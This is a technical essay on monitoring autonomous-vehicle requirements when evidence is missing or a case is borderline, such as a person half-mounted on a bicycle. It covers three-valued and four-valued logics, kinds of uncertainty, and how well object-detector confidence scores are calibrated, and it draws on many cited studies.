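Three recordings show how differently an inconclusive verdict can arise. In each of them, a person is in the vehicle's path in frame 0 only, and the vehicle does not brake in any frame that reaches the monitor. The first recording stops after frame 1. In the second, frame 1 is missing. The third is complete, but the person has one leg over the frame of a bicycle and is a borderline pedestrian, so the annotator leaves that label open. The table gives the set of states after each frame:

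| | Recording stops early | Frame 1 missing | Borderline pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 0 | due in 2 | due in 2 | nothing due, or due in 2 |
| Frame 1 | due in 1 | nothing due, or due in 1 | nothing due, or due in 1 |
| Frame 2 | not yet recorded | nothing due, or violated | nothing due, or violated |
| Frame 100 | not yet recorded | nothing due, or violated | nothing due, or violated |

Waiting for frame 2 settles the first case. If the vehicle brakes in that frame, the monitor returns to "nothing due"; otherwise, the verdict is false.

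In the second case the vehicle either braked during frame 1 or did not, and later frames cannot show which, though the brake controller's log might. A team could add an assumption, for example that the brakes always stay on for at least three frames. Since they were off in frames 0 and 2, they could not then have been on in frame 1, and the verdict becomes "false". *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds a fourth verdict for observations that contradict such an assumption. If the brakes later came on for a single frame, this verdict would replace the earlier "false".

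In the third case, no information is missing. The vehicle violated the requirement if the person counts as a pedestrian, but not if they count as a cyclist, and further frames cannot settle which word applies. If the person rides away in frame 3, that shows what they were about to do, but not which word applied in frame 0. If the vehicle later ignores a clear pedestrian, the verdict will be false, but because of that later encounter. The team can also get a verdict by stipulating that people getting on a bicycle count as pedestrians. No observation could contradict this stipulation, whereas one could contradict the assumption about the brakes.

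The algorithm ends with the same two states in the second and third cases, so a tester cannot tell from its output whether to look for a log.

The monitor also fills in each open label separately, as the free completions in model checking did. If a borderline case lasts for many frames, a team can preserve the links between the labels in those frames by running one ordinary monitor for each admissible rule for "cyclist" and accepting a verdict only when all the monitors agree.

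### Missing, repeated and indistinguishable data

A gap is more dangerous if the monitor does not detect it. Suppose the vehicle first brakes in frame 3, one frame too late. If frame 1 is lost and the monitor counts only the frames it receives, braking seems to begin on time. A repeated frame can make punctual braking look late. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) presents a logic for frames that are lost, repeated, corrupted or out of order. The logic can express which requirements are immune to which of these disturbances. For example, "the vehicle eventually brakes" is immune to repeated frames, but "the vehicle brakes within two frames" is not.

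Another common error is to treat missing information as a negative answer. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, give the example of a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One requirement is that the rover returns to base for decontamination only if there is gamma radiation. The rover returns, and the data for that moment contain nothing about gamma radiation. A standard monitor reports a violation, which would be a mistake if the sensor had failed.

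They replace each basic statement with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false", and group together statements that the monitor cannot tell apart. In a frame where gamma is neither known to be true nor known to be false, "gamma or not gamma" fails, as such statements did in the pessimistic run of Bruns and Godefroid's method.

Object lists from a detector can lead to the same error. *TRIM* (2026) notes that a detector that misses an object may produce no candidate for it at all, so there is no low confidence score to warn of the miss. A monitor that reads the list then receives an empty path as input, and the braking requirement holds trivially. *TRIM* instead monitors the activations inside a detector that works on laser scans and raises an alert when they suggest an error.

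### Intervals for sensor error

Signal temporal logic gives requirements a signed margin, and a monitor can express both kinds of missing information as an interval. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) computes the lowest and highest margin that any continuation of the signal could produce. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* (2021) also allows for measurement errors.

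Take the requirement that the distance to an object is at least 2 m in three successive readings, from a sensor with an error of up to 0.2 m. A first reading of 2.5 m has a margin between 0.3 and 0.7 m. The object could still come as close as 0 m, so the margin of the whole requirement lies between −2 and 0.7 m. A second reading of 2.3 m lowers the upper end to 0.5 m. The last reading can then lead to three results:

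| Third reading | Final margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 m | 0.1 to 0.5 m | true |
| 2.1 m | −0.1 to 0.3 m | inconclusive |
| 1.7 m | −0.5 to −0.1 m | false |

After the third reading, the monitor has no more readings to wait for, so the verdict for 2.1 m stays inconclusive. A more accurate sensor would have settled it.

Imprecise clocks can also make a verdict inconclusive. In *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022), the monitor receives only a range for the time of each event, and the verdict is inconclusive if some times in the range meet the deadline and others miss it. The tool *mstlo* (2026) lets the user choose between a verdict once all the relevant data have arrived, a verdict as soon as the outcome is certain, and intervals that narrow over time.

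Interval arithmetic can also represent a range of cut-offs. If the cut-off for "obstacle" lies between 5 and 15 cm, a 10 cm block has a margin between −5 and 5 cm, exactly as if the cut-off were 10 cm and the sensor had an error of 5 cm. A better sensor would narrow the interval only in the second case. Interval arithmetic treats the cut-offs for two identical blocks as unrelated, just as free completions label such blocks independently.

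### How often perception monitors are undecided

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a monitor reaches a verdict on real traffic, using 567 test scenes of 8.8 seconds each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The monitors estimate the margins of safety conditions from small bird's-eye images drawn from the data, rather than from a detector's list of objects. A calibration step then subtracts an allowance for error, chosen so that the lower bound it produces is correct at least 90% of the time. The monitor outputs "safe" if this bound is above zero and "uncertain" otherwise.

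They compared two designs. One predicts the margin of a condition over a whole period directly, and the other predicts it step by step and combines the results. The table gives the share of time steps in which each condition was really true and in which each design returned "safe". All the conditions had to hold over the current step and the four before it:

| Condition | Really true | "Safe", whole period | "Safe", step by step |
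|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance in front | 100% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| One safety-critical condition (τ) | 62% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| Three safety-critical conditions together | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% |

For the condition τ, the better design thus gave an uncertain verdict in about two thirds of all steps. The published precision implies that the condition held in nearly half of those steps. Of the steps the design labeled safe, 8.6% were not safe. For the three conditions together, its verdict was uncertain more than 97% of the time, so it would be of little use as a pass-or-fail test.

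These rates measure only missing evidence. Hoxha and colleagues could calculate them only because the dataset supplies a true value for every condition in every step. When a person is halfway onto a bicycle, there is no true value to compare with.

Other recent monitors return only an alarm or no alarm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns fuzzy rules for when an object detector becomes unreliable, but its safety evaluation counts only whether the monitor caught each error. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid predicates such as "pedestrian". They argue that translating sensor data into such predicates is brittle and often misses the intended meaning, so their logic works directly on the numerical representations that a neural network learns from its input.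 According to Hoxha and colleagues, this kind of logic uses a learned distance threshold to decide whether a condition holds, so two almost identical images can still fall on opposite sides of it.

### Labels and checkability

Two teams that give an LTL3 monitor the same formula and the same labelled frames get the same verdict in the same frame, so any disagreement between them must come from the labels. Bauer and colleagues assume that every basic statement is true or false in every state, so an annotator must label the half-mounted person as either a pedestrian or not. The monitor then returns "violated" for one annotator's labels and finds no violation with another's, and neither output shows that the label was in doubt.

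A third label for borderline cases records the doubt, but annotators have to agree on when to use it. If one annotator marks the person as borderline and another as a clear pedestrian, the verdict is "inconclusive" under the first label and "false" under the second. The labelling guide therefore needs two boundaries, one between clear pedestrians and borderline cases and one between borderline cases and clear cyclists.

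Somebody also has to decide what happens to a vehicle whose test ends with an inconclusive verdict. If the only unresolved labels are for borderline cases of "pedestrian", approving the vehicle has the same effect as labelling all those cases "not a pedestrian", and rejecting it has the same effect as labelling them all "pedestrian".

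## Telling borderline cases from missing evidence

The monitor in the last section returned "inconclusive" both for a lost frame, where the next step was to check the brake log, and for a person halfway onto a bicycle, where the next step was to clarify the definition.

Four scenes show the difference. In each, the question is whether a person with a bicycle is a pedestrian.

- *Fog*: the person is either walking or riding, but the camera shows only a grey shape.
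- *Half-mounted*: the person has one leg over the frame, in clear view.
- *Half-mounted in fog*: the camera shows a grey shape, and the person may be walking, riding or getting on.
- *Conflict*: the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar reports that there is none.

### One table, two readings

Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. unknown*, use four men as their example:

| | Tall | Single |
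|---|---|---|
| John | true | true |
| Paul | borderline | true |
| George | false | unknown |
| Ringo | false | false |

Paul's height is in the range where neither "tall" nor "not tall" clearly applies. George is either single or not, but we don't know which. A program could store both entries as a third value, ½. Paul's entry is complete, because there is nothing more to find out about whether he is tall, but George's is missing information. The values alone in a three-valued table therefore don't show whether it is a complete description in vague terms or an incomplete one in precise terms.

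The difference between a borderline case and missing evidence matters once a program combines entries. Strong Kleene logic gives "George is single or he is not" the middle value, which is wrong, because the statement is true whichever he is. The middle value is at least defensible for "Paul is tall or he is not", because "borderline" is then a status that a statement can really have, alongside true and false, and how "or" treats it is a convention of the language. Supervaluationists would still call the statement about Paul true, but they need an argument about vague words to show this, whereas for George it is enough that "single" is sharp.

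Ciucci and Dubois (2012), in *Three-valued logics for incomplete information and epistemic logic*, trace the error of treating "unknown" as a truth value to the common use of "it is true" to mean "I know that it is true". If the middle value means "unknown", Kleene's tables make "p or not p" true only when someone knows p or knows not p, which may be worth computing but isn't the truth value of "p or not p".

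The same confusion makes verdicts depend on wording. Suppose the vehicle brakes and the person's class is unknown. "The person is a cyclist, or the vehicle brakes" gets the value true, but the classically equivalent "The person is a cyclist, or is not a cyclist and the vehicle brakes" gets the middle value. The table also stores each entry separately. If radar shows that exactly one of two shapes in the fog is a person, the table can only list both as unknown, and "at least one of them is a person" gets the middle value even though the radar shows it is true.

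The remedy for George is to check every way of filling the gap, which is the same calculation as supervaluation, so one program can handle both. Ciucci and colleagues explain the remaining difference with a lottery. All the people who bought a ticket have the same standing as members of that set, but only one of the people who may hold the winning ticket actually has it. The precisifications of "tall" are like the ticket buyers, while the possible facts about George are like the possible winners, because only one of them is correct.

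### What each label says about the object

Lawry proposes a test based on conditioning, which means updating one's beliefs on new information. Crosscombe and Lawry (2016) state it most plainly in *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus*. You learn roughly how tall Ethel is if you are told that she is borderline short, but you learn nothing about her height if you are told that it is unknown whether she is short.

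Suppose, for example, that two dice are rolled, and "the higher score is about 3" is true if the higher score is 3, borderline if it is 2 or 4, and false otherwise. Learning that the statement is borderline reduces the 36 possible outcomes to 10 and raises the probability that the scores add up to 5 from 1/9 to 1/5. All 36 outcomes remain possible if we learn only that the statement's status is unknown. Similarly, a planner given the label "borderline pedestrian" could infer that the person is probably on a bicycle and may soon move faster.

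The second half of the test needs a qualification. "Unknown" is uninformative only when the observer's ignorance has nothing to do with the object, and the two are often related. Cameras fail more often on distant people in dark clothes, so a failure is some evidence that the person is distant or dark-clothed. Similarly, if somebody who has just measured Ethel can't say whether she is short, we learn a good deal about her height.

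### Six causes of an unclear case

Dubois, Esteva and colleagues, in *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, describe six situations in which a clean division into "yes" and "no" turns into three groups. They call the middle group "borderline" in all six, which is a wider use of the word than the one here. The table applies their scenarios to the road:

| Scenario | Road example | What would settle it |
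|---|---|---|
| The property is gradual | a 10 cm block and "obstacle" | a rule |
| A boundary exists, but the observer doesn't know it | a tester who hasn't read the labelling guide | reading the guide |
| The boundary is known, and some objects lie close to it | a 101 mm block with a cut-off of 100 mm | nothing is open |
| Several people draw different boundaries | annotators with their own rules for "cyclist" | an agreed rule |
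| Facts about the object are missing | a person in fog | a better view |
| The description has too few attributes | an object list that gives size and position but not posture | another attribute |

The person in fog belongs in the fifth row. The half-mounted person belongs in the first, or in the fourth if each annotator has a sharp rule and the rules differ. As a quick test, Dubois and colleagues suggest that a property is gradual if "very" can go before the word. "Tall" passes, but "single" and "pedestrian" don't. They offer the test only as a sufficient condition, however, and also treat nouns such as "bird" as gradual because a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For categories with several features, they advise using a few intermediate classes instead of a numerical scale. For "pedestrian", these could be pushing, scooting and standing astride.

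None of the rows fits the two contradictory sensors well. The fourth row also involves a conflict, but it is about where the boundary lies, while the sensor readings conflict about what is on the road.

### Half-mounted in fog

One number can't describe a scene that is both foggy and possibly borderline. In *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, Lawry (2014) uses the lower and upper values described earlier to cover uncertainty about the world (how tall a suspect is) as well as about language. The lower value is the probability that a statement is true, and the upper value is the probability that it is not false. The upper value minus the lower is the probability that the statement is borderline.

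Suppose that in plain fog the person is equally likely to be walking or riding. In the third scene, let the probabilities be 0.3 for walking, 0.5 for half-mounted and 0.2 for riding. For "the person is a pedestrian", this gives:

| Scene | Lower value | Upper value | Gap | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half-mounted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half-mounted in fog | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

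The midpoint is the same in the first two scenes, although the vehicle lacks a fact in one and has all the facts in the other. Lawry reluctantly calls the midpoint a "truth degree", because it measures belief, and proves that it follows Zadeh's minimum and maximum rules when the only uncertainty is about how wide the borderline ranges are. Fog breaks this condition because it adds uncertainty about the facts. Under Kleene's tables, the midpoint for "pedestrian and not pedestrian" is half the gap. The minimum rule gives 0.5 both for the half-mounted person in clear view and in plain fog, but the midpoint is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

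Uncertainty about the wording is handled in the same way. If there is a 0.4 chance that the labelling guide counts half-mounted people as cyclists, and this is independent of the posture, the probability of a borderline case in the third scene falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the upper value from 0.8 to 0.6.

When the fog lifts, the third scene becomes a clear pedestrian with probability 0.3, a clear cyclist with probability 0.2, and a borderline case with probability 0.5. In the borderline case, the gap grows from 0.5 to 1. The vehicle now has complete information about the person's posture, but a monitor with a single "inconclusive" symbol still gives the same output.

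*A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) makes a related distinction in a neural network. When the network can't tell a rose from a tulip, it assigns weight to the pair {rose, tulip}. Applying membership functions to the pair would represent this lack of knowledge as vagueness, so the method uses them only for broader concepts, which it treats as vague.

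### Two sensors that disagree

The logician Nuel Belnap designed a four-valued logic for information from conflicting sources. The value of a statement depends on what the sources report:

| Value | Does a source assert it? | Does a source deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | yes | no |
| FALSE | no | yes |
| BOTH | yes | yes |
| NONE | no | no |

In the conflict scene, "pedestrian" has the value BOTH. If neither sensor had reported anything, the value would be NONE. A three-valued monitor would merge BOTH and NONE into one middle value, although BOTH is a reason to check the sensors and NONE is a reason to get more data.

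An "or" statement counts as asserted if a source asserts either part, and as denied only if the sources deny both parts. An "and" statement counts as asserted only if the sources assert both parts, and as denied if a source denies either. These rules give odd results when one part is BOTH and the other is NONE. Suppose the sensors disagree about the pedestrian and no sensor reports on the road surface. "There is a pedestrian or the road is wet" comes out TRUE, because a sensor asserts the first part and none denies the second, although neither part is settled. "There is a pedestrian and the road is wet" comes out FALSE. Ciucci and colleagues find truth tables like these unnatural for compound statements about sharp facts. They also see no clear way to interpret the four values for vague words.

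Crosscombe and Lawry instead have both agents adopt "borderline" when one holds a statement true and the other holds it false. This is reasonable for two people who disagree about whether Ethel is short, and Crosscombe and Lawry restrict the method to statements that can have borderline cases. It would be a mistake for the two sensors if the question is whether anybody is there, because then one sensor is wrong. Agreement reached by this method is also not evidence that a statement is true. In their simulations, 100 agents began with random opinions and repeatedly combined them in pairs without observing anything. When pairs could combine despite conflicting on up to 30% of statements, almost no borderline values remained at the end.

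Sensors can also disagree because a case is borderline. If one detector labels the half-mounted person "pedestrian" and another labels them "cyclist", both may be working properly. The value BOTH records the disagreement but not its cause.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers divide uncertainty differently, into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model hasn't learned, and Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal define it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data and remains however many examples the model sees. *JUCAL* (2026) counts overlap between classes as aleatoric, because even someone who knew the exact probability of each class for each input would still face it.

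A network that has never seen a cargo bicycle has epistemic uncertainty about one, which more training images would reduce. Uncertainty about the half-mounted person is aleatoric. If half the annotators label such images "pedestrian", the best possible network outputs 0.5, and more images with the same split won't change that. Uncertainty about the person in fog is also aleatoric, because the grey shape fits walkers and riders equally well, and more such images wouldn't help. A radar reading might, and *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A team can therefore use the distinction to decide whether to collect more training data, but not whether it needs a better sensor or a rule for borderline cases.

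*Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), on detecting aircraft in images, shows how mixed the aleatoric category is. The paper counts confusion between aircraft types of similar size as aleatoric, but aircraft types aren't vague, and registration papers would settle any such case.

Recent critics doubt that the division is coherent. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss is random in one model and predictable in another that includes the coin's exact physical state. *Position* (2025) shows that definitions of epistemic uncertainty can contradict each other. If you are sure that a coin always lands the same way up but don't know which way, your epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be when measured by disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but low when measured by the number of hypotheses, because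 only two are left.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more training data would remove, conflicts with the usual measure of it. In the proof, all training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes every label in a second region. The usual measure is how much the bit would reveal about a label, so all the uncertainty in the second region counts as epistemic. But more data from the first region would never reveal the bit, while a single label from the second region would. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which new data one can collect.

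A rule in a labelling guide can be the hidden bit. Suppose the guide has a rule for half-mounted people, but every training image shows a clear case. No number of those images would reveal the rule, but one labelled image of a half-mounted person would. If the guide has no such rule, that image can't reveal one, and the case stays open until somebody writes a rule.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the chosen categories are adequate. The half-mounted person's case is closer to this kind, because it raises the question of whether "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are the right two classes. But a team can deal with that case by adding a class or a rule, while the paper holds that its third kind of uncertainty can't have a strict formal treatment.

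Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would start from the decision instead, because they measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. Being unsure whether someone is a pedestrian or a cyclist adds no loss if the vehicle must slow down equally for both, but it matters if the vehicle must stop at a crossing only for pedestrians. The calculation then needs a loss for driving past each kind of person. No fact about the street determines that loss for the half-mounted person, so the team has to decide whether driving past them counts as an error.

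### Two remedies

When evidence is missing, the vehicle needs more sensing or should drive slower to give its sensors more time before it arrives. Neither helps with a borderline case, such as someone astride a bicycle in full sunlight, because the person is already clearly visible. The team needs a rule for such cases and should write it before the test, because afterwards everyone will know which rule would let the vehicle pass, and that could bias the choice.

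The cautious instruction "if in doubt, treat the person as a pedestrian" may well be a good one for both cases, but its role differs between them. For the person in fog, it is a temporary measure that ends when the view clears. Applying it to the half-mounted person is a permanent decision about what "pedestrian" means. The team should record it as such, because otherwise the vehicle will fail a test whose author decided the other way.

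A monitor can distinguish borderline cases from missing evidence by listing every status that is still possible. For "pedestrian", the list is {true, false} in plain fog, {borderline} for the half-mounted person in clear view, and {true, borderline, false} for the third scene. More than one entry means that evidence is missing, and a "borderline" entry means that the requirement may need a rule; both apply to the third scene.

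### Does better evidence change the answer?

The monitor can produce such lists only if somebody has decided which postures are borderline. A simple diagnostic is to improve the evidence and see whether the answer changes:

1. Give the annotators the labelling guide and the best evidence available, such as a closer image, later frames or data from another sensor.
2. Ask them first for the facts (where the person's feet are, whether the bicycle is moving) and then for the class.
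3. If they now agree on a class, evidence was missing. If they agree on the facts but still can't settle on a class, the case is borderline.

The diagnostic mostly gives the right result on the four scenes. A closer image resolves the plain fog scene but leaves the half-mounted person undecided. In the third scene, a closer image resolves the posture, and also the class unless the person turns out to be half-mounted. In the conflict scene, a third sensor may show which of the first two sensors was wrong, or that both were recording someone getting onto a bicycle.

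Checking whether better evidence changes the answer doesn't work when that evidence no longer exists. Nobody can recover a lost frame or look again at a person who has disappeared behind a van, so the answer stays the same even though the case isn't borderline. The team can instead ask whether the class would be clear for each way the facts could have been. If the person could only have been walking or riding, the class would be clear either way, so the problem is missing evidence.

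Annotators sometimes change their minds about a borderline image with no new evidence, so a changed answer after a closer look may not mean that evidence was missing. Showing a second group the original image again gives a baseline rate of change.

Epistemicists would object to the word "borderline" in step 3. In their view, the half-mounted person's class is unknown, and the diagnostic can't detect this because no evidence would reveal the class, but the team needs a rule for the case whether or not they are right.

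More seriously, the diagnostic depends on which facts count as relevant. Suppose the half-mounted person rides away two seconds later. The later frames show that the person is a cyclist if the guide defines a cyclist as someone who is setting off on a bicycle, but the case stays borderline if the guide defines a cyclist by posture. Two teams with different guides can therefore apply the diagnostic correctly to the same recording and reach different results, so a guide has to list the relevant facts before anyone can tell whether some are missing.

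## What an object detector's confidence score measures

The last section's test for borderline cases relies on questioning annotators. In a moving vehicle, the labels come instead from an object detector, a neural network that outputs boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 for "pedestrian" could be a probability, a membership degree or neither.

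### How a detector computes a score

A typical detector works as follows:

1. The network generates hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes.
2. For each box, it computes a number for every class, called a logit, which can be positive or negative.
3. A function converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1. A sigmoid converts each logit z separately, to 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A softmax instead divides each e^z by the sum of these values over all classes, so that the scores add up to 1.
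4. Some detectors multiply the class score by an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all.
5. Where several boxes overlap heavily, non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others. Detection transformers, a newer design, mostly do without this step.

Step 3 matters for the person with one leg over a bicycle frame. Under a softmax, a higher score for "cyclist" lowers the score for "pedestrian", whereas separate sigmoids can give both classes 0.8 or both 0.1. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) studied six detectors, most of which score each class separately. By default, such detectors report only the highest class score for each box.

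During training, a candidate box that matches an annotated pedestrian has the target 1 for "pedestrian", and any other box has the target 0. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for a score p when the target is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. If 70% of the boxes with a certain appearance have the target 1, their average loss is lowest at p = 0.7. Cross-entropy therefore pushes scores towards the frequencies of annotators' labels, regardless of why the labels vary.

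Many detectors use a variant called focal loss, which gives less weight to boxes the network already classifies well. With the common focusing exponent of 2 and no class weights, the score that minimizes average loss in this example is about 0.58 instead of 0.7. Penquitt and colleagues suspect that such weighting helps detection but makes it harder to match scores to human judgement.

### Calibration and what counts as right

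If the score is a probability, detections with a score of 0.7 should be right 70% of the time. A detector is calibrated if this holds at every score. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) explains for classifiers and detectors. The tester groups detections into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its precision, the share of its detections that are right. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of detections in each bin.

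Suppose one bin contains 60 detections with an average score of 0.8, of which 42 are right, and another contains 40 with an average score of 0.4, of which 20 are right. The precisions are 0.7 and 0.5. Each bin is off by 0.1, so the calibration error is 0.1, even though the first bin is overconfident and the second is underconfident.

Someone also has to decide how much a detector's box must overlap the annotator's box for the detection to count as correct. The standard measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives 0.5 as a common threshold. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) shows an image with two detected cars whose boxes have overlaps of 0.74 and 0.48. At a threshold of 0.5 only the first detection is correct, but both would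 be correct at 0.45 and neither at 0.75.

The threshold is also much stricter for small objects. A box shifted 2 pixels sideways has an overlap of 0.90 with a person 40 pixels wide, but only 0.33 with a person 4 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting tiny people in infrared images from drones, therefore replaces the overlap with a measure that doesn't depend on size.

*Beyond Classification* (2023) averages the calibration error over several overlap thresholds instead of using a single cut-off. Kuzucu and colleagues object that a box whose overlap lies between two thresholds counts as correct at one threshold and wrong at the other, so no score suits it. They propose using the overlap itself as the target, so the second car should score 0.48. This removes the cut-off for the box but not for the class. If the detector draws a perfect box around the half-mounted person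 and assigns the class "pedestrian", the target is 1 if the annotator wrote "pedestrian" and 0 if "cyclist".

The labels can also be incomplete. Penquitt and colleagues had annotators search four public datasets again for objects, and had at least 11 people classify each one. The new labels contain 40% more objects than the original labels in COCO, a collection of everyday images, and 60% more in KITTI. Part of the KITTI increase comes from regions that the original annotators had marked as "don't care". A detector that finds one of the missing pedestrians is marked wrong under the original labels, even though the new labels include that pedestrian.

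A tester must also decide which detections to include. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors and found that RS R-CNN had the worst calibration when they included detections scoring above 0.3, but the best when they included only those scoring above 0.7. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies 3D object detectors, deals with this by reporting the calibration error at twelve thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

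Once a team has fixed the labels, the overlap threshold, the bins and which scores to include, it can check the requirement "calibration error below 2 percentage points". The requirement applies to the detector's average behaviour on a dataset, but doesn't determine whether a particular person counts as a pedestrian.

### How well calibrated detectors are

Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural classifiers tend to be overconfident and that a simple rescaling of their outputs corrects much of this. Fabian Küppers and colleagues extended the measurement of calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, to detectors in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) and found that this error was larger near the edges of an image. Kemal Oksuz and colleagues added the quality of the box to the measure in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors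 via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023).

Kuzucu and colleagues tested D-DETR, a detection transformer, on half of COCO's validation images and used the other half to fit corrections. The uncorrected calibration error was 12.8 percentage points. Cal-DETR, a method that adjusts the training, reduced it to 8.7. Isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the value of an increasing step function fitted to the held-out images, reduced it to 1.3, and Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the logits, reduced it to 0.9. But when they fitted the isotonic regression on images from a different dataset, the error rose to 14.2, above the uncorrected 12.8.

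Penquitt and colleagues measured six detectors on COCO at an overlap threshold of 0.5, using the original labels:

| Detector | Raw error (percentage points) | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L | 9.8 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | 6.8 | 0.11 |
| Grounding DINO | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.5 | 0.017 |
| OWL-ViT | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| RT-DETR-L | 1.0 | 0.017 |

These raw errors are not comparable with the 12.8 for D-DETR, which covers only scores above 0.3. Detectors output many boxes with scores near zero, almost all of them wrong, and including these lowers the average error.

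A low average error can also hide large errors for some objects. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) studied detectors that accept any phrase as a class and compute the score from the similarity between the phrase and a region of the image. The detectors' scores were too low for objects of every size, and the average gap between score and precision was 0.38 for small objects and 0.21 for large ones. If the same holds on the road, a score of 0.3 for a distant pedestrian is stronger evidence than the same score for a near one.

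Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, can state how confident they are. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, argue that a single confidence score doesn't distinguish errors of perception from errors of reasoning, and train models to give a separate confidence for each. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested models with this training on ten benchmarks. Calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.12 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.40 to 0.08 for one with 8 billion. But hiding a model's reasoning from it raised its confidence on most benchmarks. A stated confidence can therefore match average accuracy without depending on the reasoning that led to the answer.

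### The score as a membership degree

A membership degree for "pedestrian" would have to rank people in clear view as competent speakers do, with someone pushing a bicycle above someone sitting on one. It would also have to stay the same when only the visibility changes, because fog doesn't affect how much someone counts as a pedestrian.

Soon and Hsieh's measurements count against the second condition. They ran Grounding DINO on 640 image-category pairs from COCO. With a phrase such as "a dog", the average score was 0.18 for small objects, 0.32 for medium ones and 0.52 for large ones. A distant dog is as much a dog as a near one, so the score must depend on something other than how well the word fits.

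They also kept the image and box fixed and made the phrase more general, from "a dog" to "a pet", "an animal" and "an object". Across eight categories, the average score fell from 0.40 for the most specific phrase to 0.19 for "an object". Since every dog is an object, anything must belong to "object" at least as much as it belongs to "dog", so these scores can't be membership degrees.

The evidence on ranking is less direct. Penquitt and colleagues compared scores with the shares of annotators who chose each class, using a distance that is 0% for identical distributions and 100% for distributions that don't overlap. For the four detectors with separate class scores, the average distance on correctly located COCO objects was between 33% and 75%, even after recalibration. A detector with scores this far from the annotators' shares could still rank the cases correctly. Part of the gap probably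 exists because a recalibrated score allows for the chance that a box contains no object, while the annotators judged boxes that other people had drawn around objects.

### Why the benchmark leaves the scale open

Developers mostly compare detectors by average precision. To compute it for a class, a tester sorts the detections from highest score to lowest. At each point down the list, the tester records the precision so far and the recall, which is the share of labelled objects found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall.

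As Penquitt and colleagues point out, the scores are used only to sort the list. Squaring them turns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 into 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 but keeps their order, so the area under the curve stays the same. The same is true of any rescaling that preserves the order. Kuzucu and colleagues reduced D-DETR's calibration error from 12.8 to 0.9 with Platt scaling, and its average precision stayed at 44.1%.

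A correction that adjusts scores differently for different objects can change the ranking of detections. Soon and Hsieh raised the scores of small and medium objects relative to large ones, which cut the calibration error for small objects from 0.102 to 0.047. Average precision on images with both small and large objects fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because more false detections moved up the ranking.

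Two detectors with the same average precision can give the same pedestrian scores of 0.9 and 0.5, so a requirement that every pedestrian score at least 0.5 would mean something different for each detector. A raw score's only fixed meaning is its rank among the detector's other scores. After calibration, it estimates how often the detector's label and box would agree with an annotator's on images like those used for calibration.

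### A pedestrian in fog and a borderline case in sunlight

Suppose a calibrated detector gives a "pedestrian" score of 0.5 to 100 grey shapes in fog and to 100 people standing astride bicycles in sunlight. Half of the grey shapes are pedestrians and the others are posts. Annotators label half of the people astride bicycles as pedestrians. So 100 of the 200 detections are right, as a score of 0.5 requires. But the pedestrians in the fog are definite pedestrians whom the camera can't make out, while the people astride bicycles are borderline cases in full view. Because both groups get the same score, it doesn't show whether the vehicle needs a better view or the team needs a rule for labelling borderline cases.

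If the team adopts the rule that people astride a bicycle are cyclists, only 50 of the 200 detections are right. The precision at this score falls to 0.25, although the images and the detector haven't changed. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling use only the score, so refitting either one would lower every 0.5 to 0.25. The detector would then be underconfident about the grey shapes, half of which are still pedestrians.

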